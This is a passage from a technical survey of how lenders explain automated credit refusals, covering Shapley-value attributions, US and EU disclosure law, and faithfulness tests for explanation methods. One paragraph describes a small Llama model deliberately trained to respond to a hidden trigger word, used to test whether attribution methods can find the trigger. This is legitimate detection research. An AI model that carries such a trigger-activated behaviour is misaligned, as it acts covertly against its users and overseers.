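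More generally, take an interaction among t features, g of which belong to the same group and the rest to none. The members' separate shares add up to g/t of the effect, while the group treated as a single feature gets 1/(t − g + 1). The two differ only if the interaction includes at least two members of the group and at least one feature outside it, so an interaction between just two features can't cause a discrepancy. In the running example, f = 2D + U + 3US, card use and short history therefore get 4 points together whichever way the lender calculates it.

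The difference can change which reason is the main one. If C also adds 0.5 points by itself, summing the contributions of A and B gives their group 2 points and C 1.5, but switching A and B together gives the group 1.5 and C 2.

Both calculations satisfy completeness, so the total is no basis for choosing between them. Switching the group as a block has two advantages for a notice. It scores fewer impossible mixtures of features, and it measures the contribution of the group that the notice will name. A lender that sums the separate values because the software has already produced them is reporting a different quantity.

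The choice of groups also needs a justification beyond the arithmetic. If the lender in the running example treats late payments and card use as one reason, "management of existing accounts", that reason gets 4.5 points and short history ranks last with 1.5. If it combines card use with short history instead, the pair ranks first with 4 points and late payments get 2.

### What US credit law requires

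The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B sets out the details. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

According to the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Neither the statute nor the regulation defines "principal", and the commentary says that no single method is required. It gives two examples:

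- Find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.
- Find the factors on which it fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either example.

The two examples can give different results. On the earlier scorecard, an applicant earned 20 points on feature A and 25 on feature B, while all applicants averaged 30 and 42. Suppose people who barely passed averaged 45 and 40.

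| | Applicant's points | Below the average of those who barely passed | Below the average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Feature B | 25 | 15 | 17 |

The main reason is A by the first method and B by the second, and the lender may send either.

Both methods also assume that every factor has its own score. This is true of a scorecard, but the commentary gives no rule for dividing an interaction such as 3US among its factors. Shapley values are a natural extension because, on a scorecard, they match the number of points each factor scores below average. That match doesn't show that they divide interactions as the law would require.

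Some refusals can be explained without attributions. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy, whatever the model's contributions are. If a scoring model and a loan officer both assess the application, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used an outside agency's credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors don't replace the lender's own reasons, because they explain the agency's score and the lender may have refused the application for another reason.

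### Withdrawn guidance and a surviving duty

For three years, the CFPB also had guidance on complex models. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they used, and that they could not defend themselves by saying a model was too opaque to understand. An endnote added that post-hoc explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. A second circular from the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that rely on the checklist in the sample forms when its reasons don't fit the case.

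The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau said it wanted only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise action against firms that departed from the withdrawn documents.

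Guidance of this kind doesn't bind lenders, so withdrawing it didn't change their legal duty to give accurate reasons. The rule against ticking the closest available box also still applies, because it is in the regulation's own appendix. The main loss is the endnote, without which the bureau has no stated position on how lenders should check a post-hoc explanation.

A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination because of its disproportionate effect on a protected group. The rule took effect on July 21, according to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It amends four sections of the regulation, but not section 1002.9, which governs notices. The bureau's overview page, *12 CFR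 Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action among the topics covered.

Lenders are still prohibited from deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies. A notice is a poor tool for detecting them, because "rental history" is an accurate reason for a refusal based on that feature, whether or not the feature is a proxy.

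### Contributions against corrections

Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure of Nair and colleagues, which makes it one of the better-documented methods to come from a lender. Shanklin and colleagues examined whether it picks the right reasons. They first worked out that it implicitly maximises the correlation between two numbers, measured when random groups of factors are reset to the reference's values with the same weights as KernelSHAP. The first number is how far the score falls, and the second is the share of the factors named in the notice that are in the reset group. Among notices of a fixed length, the one with the highest correlation names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

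The running example has three possible notices with two reasons:

| Notice | Average Shapley value | Correlation | Applicant's score after correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use and late payment | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Card use and short history | 2 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Late payment and short history | 1.75 | 0.22 | 1 |

The first two columns necessarily give the same order, but the last one differs. The procedure therefore doesn't rank notices by how much their advice would help.

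Writing the procedure this way shows that it involves two choices, which reference to use and how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the approval threshold suits the purpose of a notice, which is to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. The first method in the commentary also uses applicants who barely passed. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile.

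The second applicant in that illustration has a probability of 29.4%, only 0.22 log-odds above the 25% threshold, yet the procedure divides a gap of 3.24. Credit history ranks first, accounting for 1.93 of that gap, and inquiries rank second with 1.17. Because the contribution from inquiries is five times the shortfall, having fewer of them would very probably have been enough for approval. The applicant can wait for old inquiries to drop out of the count, but the notice lists credit history first, which takes longer to improve, and doesn't show how near the applicant was to approval.

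Shanklin and colleagues give a counterexample in which features interact. A short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points to the log-odds only when they occur together. Delinquency independently adds 3 points, and inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

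A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either omitted factor would lower the score more than correcting either listed one. If the applicant had missed approval by 3.5 points, only correcting an omitted factor would be enough on its own. The omission is most harmful when the data are wrong. If the credit bureau had misreported utilisation, which the notice omits, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

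Ranking by single corrections has the opposite weakness. Suppose instead that a penalty of 8 points applies if the history is short or the utilisation is high, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets zero and the notice again lists delinquency and inquiries. Shapley values give the two factors 4 points each, which puts them at the top. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose single corrections as a replacement. They conclude that anyone who uses Shapley values for notices still has to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons an applicant is given first.

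The rankings by Shapley value and by single effect both score factors one at a time, although the applicant receives them as a set. In the counterexample, correcting the two factors with the largest Shapley values lowers the score by 5.5. Correcting the two with the largest single effects lowers it by 4, because correcting either one removes the same 4 points. Correcting delinquency and one factor from the interaction lowers it by 7, the most of any pair, but these are not the top two factors in either ranking.

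A lender could search for that set directly. Twelve groups give only 495 possible notices of four reasons, so the computation is trivial. In the either-or case, the search would correctly choose short history and high utilisation. But in the first case it would name one of two equally important factors and leave out the other, and the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason.

In the running example, correcting any two of the three features would get the applicant approved, but card use is the only one that would be enough by itself. The usual notice lists card use first and the late payment second. It doesn't explain that correcting card use alone would be enough, and US law doesn't require the lender to add this.

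The tools that lenders buy for this purpose have had little independent testing. The best-known study is a 2023 report by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. They tested explanation tools from several companies on consumer-lending models and found that no single tool was best for every task. Shanklin and colleagues point out that these tests used their own criteria to judge the stated reasons. As the examples above show, a tool that ranks factors by contribution can do badly on a test of corrections even when it calculates the contributions correctly. Shanklin and colleagues also looked at other tools for producing notices, but found less detail about how those tools select reasons.

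### Assumptions behind the advice

A notice can identify the right features and still be hard to act on. Barocas and colleagues describe four assumptions that people tend to make when they treat a short list of features as useful advice. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, which came up earlier in the example of the applicant whose better-paid job reset their length of employment.

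To say which change is smallest, a lender needs an exchange rate between unlike features, such as income and years in a job. Software usually bases this rate on the spread of each feature in the training data. A year of employment might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the same applicant could get different advice. These rates have little to do with how hard each change would be for the applicant.

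This objection is strongest against counterfactual explanations, which have to measure distance. Contributions in log-odds already share a unit, but they depend on the data in another way, through the reference, because the 75th percentile of income depends on who the lender's customers are.

Lenders also tend to assume that the features matter only for this decision. Someone who reads "length of employment" might stay in a job with poor health insurance to improve their chances of a loan. The list can also do harm through what it omits. An applicant told to raise their income and reduce their debts may change jobs without knowing that staying in the same job also improves their chances under the model.

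The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in only one direction and has only two outcomes. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice for a year may face a different model. Some legal scholars have proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must honour. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant can overshoot. Lenders also set interest rates, so advice that helps an applicant get a loan at a high rate may not help them get a lower rate.

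These gaps leave the lender with a lot of discretion. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could steer applicants towards the interest rate that earns it the most. Lenders would have to collect far more private information to tailor the advice to each person's life. Showing applicants many alternatives would avoid this data collection, but enough alternatives would reveal the model.

Turning every notice into advice can also hide the main reason for a decision. Counterfactual explanations favour features that are easy to change, even when the decision depended mainly on something the applicant can't change, possibly something unlawful to use. A lender that wants to help applicants contest a refusal and reapply should therefore send both the principal reasons and a counterfactual, and label each.

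### What other laws ask for

European law puts less weight on ranking. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the case behind the Court of Justice's judgment of February 27, 2025. A mobile-phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the firm had reached it. The Court held that the explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm had used and how. Giving her the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation would not be enough.

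The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a list of contributions. In the running example, it would single out card use. A lender could produce such an explanation for a model of any complexity by rescoring the application, without a rule for dividing interactions among features, but would still have to decide which changes to try.

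Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The person affected can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. "Main elements" resembles "principal reasons", but the article gives no method for selecting them. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

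Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026, loan applicants can ask for a person to step in when a lender has assessed their creditworthiness by automated means. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. A human reviewer can notice a wrong entry or an unusual circumstance that no attribution method would detect, but a reviewer who sees only the top few reasons may check only those.

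Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a different kind of disclosure. Banks will have to tell customers when AI affects decisions about them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

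A full list of the data requires no reference, no grouping and no Shapley values. With such a list, the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' counterexample would have seen the wrong utilisation figure, which ranked too low to be named. But in an unordered list of hundreds of entries, an applicant could easily miss the one that mattered.

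## How faithfulness is tested

Lenders and employers can run several explanation methods on the same decision, and these often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

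### Measuring disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement by what people did compare, mainly the top features, their order and their signs. Two of their six measures are

feature agreement = features that appear in both top-k lists ÷ k

rank agreement = features in the same position in both top-k lists ÷ k

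In the credit example, where f = 2D + U + 3US, Shapley values rank card use first and the late payment second. Ranking features by the effect of switching off each one alone puts card use first and the short history second. With k = 2, both measures equal 1/2.

The experiments compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients) on tables, news articles and photographs. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when ranking large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

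Chance alone produces some agreement between methods, and it produces more when there are fewer features. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three, so feature agreement on COMPAS could not fall below 0.6. Rank agreement between two random orders averages one divided by the number of features, which is 0.14 for COMPAS and about 0.02 for a 44-word article. A value just under 0.1 on the articles is therefore low but well above chance. The effect of feature count also makes it harder to interpret the finding that methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has twenty features, than on COMPAS.

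The gradient methods formed two groups on the tabular data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a reference. Much of the disagreement probably comes from reporting different quantities, as when one analyst lists a scorecard's coefficients and another lists an applicant's points.

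Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*GRANITE* (2026) later narrowed the definition of disagreement, counting two explanations of the same kind as disagreeing only if they differ in how they fill in absent features or treat interactions. It then looks for groups of cases within which the explanations agree. In the credit example, one such group is everyone with high card use, whose score is 1 + 2D + 3S. Within this group, every method assigns 2 to the late payment and 3 to the short history. Card use gets 0 because everyone in the group has high card use. The methods therefore agree partly because the comparison is now limited to this group.

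A method can also give different attributions when it is run more than once on the same case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares such runs and notes that small numerical differences between them can still change which features rank highest.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree. This changes the model rather than the explanations, and two methods can still agree on a wrong list. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each follows from different assumptions. Researchers have therefore tried to test each list against the model.

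### Removing the reasons or keeping only them

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2020 for passages of text that supposedly determined a language model's answer. If R is the set of features named as reasons, s is the model's score and x is the case, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the real reasons should lower the score a lot. Lower sufficiency is better, because the real reasons should be enough to keep the score up. DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the model's answer, but log-odds give the same order in the credit example:

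| Reasons named | Score with them removed | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use and late payment | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Card use and short history | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Late payment and short history | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Card use and late payment are the best pair by comprehensiveness, and card use and short history are the best by sufficiency. The results differ because of the 3-point interaction between card use and short history. Removing either feature removes all 3 points, so they count toward the comprehensiveness of any pair that contains at least one of the two, but toward the sufficiency of only the pair that contains both.

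In this example, each pair's Shapley values add up to the average of the points lost when the pair is removed and the points kept when only the pair remains. That average is 4.5 for the first pair, 4 for the second and 3.5 for the third. The same holds for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, because when a pair contains only one of two interacting features, removing the pair loses the whole interaction and keeping only the pair retains none of it.

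A lender who cares only about the decision would see less conflict. Removing any of the three pairs brings the score below 2.5 and gets the applicant approved. Keeping only the first pair or only the second still leads to a refusal, but keeping only the late payment and the short history does not.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness depends on how many reasons are in the list. To avoid choosing a number, researchers can plot a *deletion curve* by removing the features one at a time, from the top of the list down, and recording the score after each step. With a good list, the score falls early, so a low average score is better. Some researchers instead report the average fall, called the *area over the perturbation curve*. For an *insertion curve*, they start from the reference and restore the features in the same order, so a high average score is better.

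| Order of the list | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, late payment, short history | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 2.50 |
| Card use, short history, late payment | 6, 2, 2, 0 | 2.50 | 0, 1, 4, 6 | 2.75 |
| Late payment, card use, short history | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 2.50 | 0, 2, 3, 6 | 2.75 |
| Short history, late payment, card use | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 2.00 |

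The first row, the Shapley order, does best on deletion but worse than the next two rows on insertion. The second and fourth rows have the same deletion average, although one puts card use first and the other puts it last.

The results also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. In the wafer experiment by Jia and colleagues, blurring pixels instead of zeroing them changed which explanations did best.

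### Predicting changes in the score

The tests so far use only the order of the features or the choice of reasons. *Infidelity*, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the numbers. It treats the contributions φ as a prediction of how much the score will fall when someone subtracts a change I from the input:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

If the perturbation I switches features from 1 to 0, φ·I is the sum of their contributions. Lower infidelity is better. *Faithfulness correlation* compares the same two quantities for random sets of features of a fixed size, but measures only whether they rise and fall together. Doubling every contribution leaves the correlation unchanged but generally changes the infidelity.

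The tester still has to decide which changes to make. The next table compares the applicant's Shapley values with the effect of switching off each feature alone. It lists contributions in the order late payment, card use and short history.

| Test | Shapley values (2, 2.5, 1.5) | Single effects (2, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 1.5 | 0 |
| Infidelity, removing two at a time | 1.5 | 3 |
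| Correlation, removing one at a time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation, removing two at a time | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Predictions from the single effects are perfect when one feature changes. When two change, they are worse than predictions from the Shapley values because the single effects count the interaction twice. Both tests use the same formula, model and applicant.

### The claim behind a list

Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicts like these are to be expected. They describe a faithfulness measure by three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. The measures above differ as follows:

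| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score falls | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | All other features removed | Score stays high | One comparison only |
| Deletion curve | Top features removed step by step | Score falls | Average |
| Insertion curve | Top features restored step by step | Score is high | Average |
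| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | Score changes by the predicted amount | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Score changes in line with the prediction | Correlation |

Eight of the ten measures can be written in a common form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The other two add random noise to the features and count changes in the score in either direction. If a feature helped the applicant, disturbing it would change the score, so such a measure would rate a list higher for including that feature, even if the list was meant to give reasons for refusal.

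Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20, where switching a feature on never lowers the score. They give three lists of contributions:

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
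| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list wins one test. The values are exact, so more data or computing power would not change them.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so it can only be judged once someone specifies what the explanation claims. A list of features such as "card use and late payment" could mean that the refusal depended on these two features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they would have been enough by themselves, which sufficiency tests. A list of numbers could be a prediction about what happens when features change, or just a ranking. They think the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it should determine which claim it makes, and they work through the case of US credit notices.

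The rival view is that some measures are wrong. Shanklin and colleagues quote one earlier study's conclusion that certain measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In the credit example, the score falls by 6 when one pair is removed and by 4 when the other is. Neither number contains an error that a better measure could correct, so the example supports Shanklin and colleagues against a general version of this view.

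Even when the claim is fixed, a measure can be a bad test of it. The framework's formal conditions would allow a measure that rates a list highly when removing its features leaves the score unchanged. This measure would give its highest rating to a list of irrelevant features, so it would be a bad test of reasons for refusal. Describing a measure in terms of the three choices therefore shows what it tests, but not whether anyone should use it. Even a measure that suits the claim can give unreliable results, for example if it uses too few samples or relies on scores for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

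The framework also covers only claims about the scores a model gives to different inputs. The two networks used earlier to illustrate relevance propagation produced matching scores for each applicant but calculated them differently, so none of these eight measures can distinguish them. Testing a claim about how a network works internally requires changing the network itself.

### Retraining without the top features

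When features are removed from the inputs to a trained model, its score may fall because it has lost information or because it was not trained on inputs with such gaps. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, to separate the two causes. The tester ranks the features, removes the top ones from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls.

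Hooker and colleagues first tried this on image classifiers. Removing the pixels that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Only some methods that combined many noisy estimates did better than random selection. The experiment also showed how much retraining matters, because a network retrained with 90% of the pixels removed at random still classified about 63% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

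In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used the test on models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. They trained boosted trees on 13 features, such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's past accuracy. They ranked the features by the average size of their TreeSHAP contributions and compared this ranking with two older ones. *Split gain* measures how much splitting on a feature improved the trees during training, and *permutation importance* measures how much shuffling the feature's values lowers accuracy. The table gives the AUC after retraining on the larger dataset, where the full model reached 0.777. A lower AUC means that the ranking found more important features.

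| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

All three rankings beat random removal here, and none is consistently best. Padi and colleagues conclude that a reasonable importance ranking passes the test, not that Shapley values are especially faithful. They also note that they tested rankings for the whole model, so the results don't show that the explanation for any one student is faithful.

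The test also helped find mistakes in the data. In an earlier version of the smaller dataset, the AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.816 as the number of removed features went from one to three, although removing important features should not improve it. The cause was duplicate rows that leaked the correct answers into the features, and the rise disappeared after Padi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset.

ROAR's own weakness is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier example, the model is 2D and the data includes an unused copy of the late-payment column, so a faithful list puts the original column first. But if a tester removes the original and retrains, the new model will use the copy and lose no accuracy, and the faithful list will appear to have failed. ROAR measures how much of a removed feature's information the other features can't replace, so its results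 describe the data more than the lender's model.

### Randomising the model

A simpler test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such *sanity checks* in 2018. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and tested whether the explanations changed. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

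Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same pictures after the upper layers were randomised. Its pictures had looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without using anything the network has learned.

In lending, software could fail in the same way if it ranked an applicant's features by how common they are among defaulters. The list would look sensible, but it would be the same for every model the lender might use. Passing the check is still weak evidence of faithfulness. Every way of dividing 3US between card use and short history would pass, because each would change if the lender altered the model.

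### Models with a known answer

Because the correct explanation is usually unknown, one approach is to generate data from a formula, train a model on them and check whether the explanations match the formula. But the model may not have learned the formula. If the formula uses short history and the model ignores it, a list that leaves it out is faithful but gets marked wrong. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) uses "blame problem" to mean the difficulty of telling whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

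Testing explanations on a model whose contributions can be read directly avoids the problem. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) did this with logistic regression and naive Bayes, which both add up one amount per feature in log-odds. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) extended the test to curves, interactions and neural networks built as sums. It measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

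| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices, additive network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| Home-equity loans, additive curves | 0.003 | not available | 0.949 |
| Home-equity loans, additive network | 0.001 | not available | 0.193 |
| Handwritten digits, image network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 |

SHAP does far better than the others, but the test favours it. On a purely additive model, interventional Shapley values equal the centred contributions by definition, and Carmichael and Scheirer calculated the averages for the correct answer from the same background data that they gave SHAP. They were surprised that SHAPR did worse. At least part of SHAPR's "error" is a difference in definition, because it estimates the conditional values that Aas and colleagues recommend, which differ from a model's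 own terms when features are correlated.

LIME calculates each feature's contribution as a slope times the feature's value. The result can be far from the height of the model's curve, especially where the curve levels off, which is a good reason not to read LIME's output as the model's own contributions.

When a model contained interactions, Carmichael and Scheirer added up the contributions of the features involved and compared the total with the correct one. In the credit example, the correct total for card use and short history is 4. A list that gives all 4 points to short history would pass, so the test doesn't show whether a method divides interactions sensibly. Even so, across 2,000 artificial models, every method's error grew as the models got more features and more complex interactions.

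In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each had one known behaviour. The table shows mean squared errors for three of these networks.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature changes another's weight | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
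| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

All five methods give the correct attributions for the weighted sum. The second test is harder to interpret, because Lee and colleagues had to choose the correct answer for an interaction. They calculated it by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and the result matches gradient times input exactly. Shapley values divide interactions among the features by design, so they may score lower because they follow a different convention.

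KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, but KernelSHAP's error on the "and" rule is 35 times as large. Most of that error therefore probably comes from poor estimation.

The tests also exposed a mistake in Captum, a popular software library. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference back through a network, should assign zero attribution to features that raise the score of every possible answer equally. Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 on this test because it applied a correction at the wrong stage, which is a mistake whatever one's view of interactions or references. Applying the correction where the original method specifies reduced the error to zero.

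Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of each method's attribution went to that word. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing one token at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger word (a score of 1.00). Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients only 0.04, even though Integrated Gradients had no errors in the table above. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path between two words, which passes through inputs that aren't words.

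*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* warns that explanation methods that succeed on simple models may not succeed on the complex ones they were designed for. Failure is more informative, because users have no reason to trust a method on a large network if it explains a weighted sum incorrectly.

### Testing features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested explanations that rank a language model's internal features instead of its input words. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as thousands of features, most of which are zero at any moment. They trained a small classifier on the features of GPT-2, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to explain the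 classifier. To measure a feature's real effect, they set it to zero and recorded how GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

The test compares local SHAP values, calculated for one sentence, with values averaged over many sentences. The figures are rank correlations between these values and the measured effects, averaged over 100 sentences, for a linear classifier. "Size" ignores whether the effect was positive or negative, and "direction" takes it into account.

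| | Local SHAP | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Size, all candidate features | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Size, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Direction, all candidate features | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Local SHAP ranked features by size much better than the averaged values only when inactive features were included. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero, and local SHAP uses each sentence's own activations, which the averages ignore. Among active features, its advantage disappeared. With a small neural network as the classifier, the averaged values did clearly better, at 0.37 against 0.08. Local SHAP kept its advantage in direction in both cases, though the local correlations were weak.

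The same thing could happen in a test of credit explanations. If a model has features for 50 kinds of adverse record and an applicant has three, a method can score well just by giving zero attribution to the other 47. Leaving out features on which the applicant matches the reference would make the test harder and more useful.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also added or deleted emotional words in sentences and checked whether SHAP could identify the internal features that had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 for added words but only 0.52 for deleted words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

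The low correlations may be partly because SHAP explained the classifier, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. An explanation could be faithful to the classifier and still predict effects in the language model poorly. Comparing the explanation methods only with each other did not reveal this mismatch. For the neural classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed shifted each of 116 features by a set amount instead of setting it to zero, and none of the three methods' averaged values had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the effects.

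## Proven limits, unstable rankings and manipulation

The tests in the previous section compare one explanation with another. Researchers have also proved that nobody can answer some questions from feature attributions alone, however accurate the software.

### What a contribution doesn't reveal about nearby cases

Suppose a model's only feature is card use. A refused applicant uses 60% of the card limit, and the reference uses 20%. Completeness then fixes the contribution of card use, because it has to equal the difference between the two scores. Here are four curves the model might have learned:

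| Curve | Score at 20% | Score at 50% | Score at 60% | Score at 70% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Curves A, B and C give the same contribution, but using a little less of the limit would lower the score under A, raise it under B and leave it unchanged under C. Curve D matches A from 50% to 70%, but its contribution is zero.

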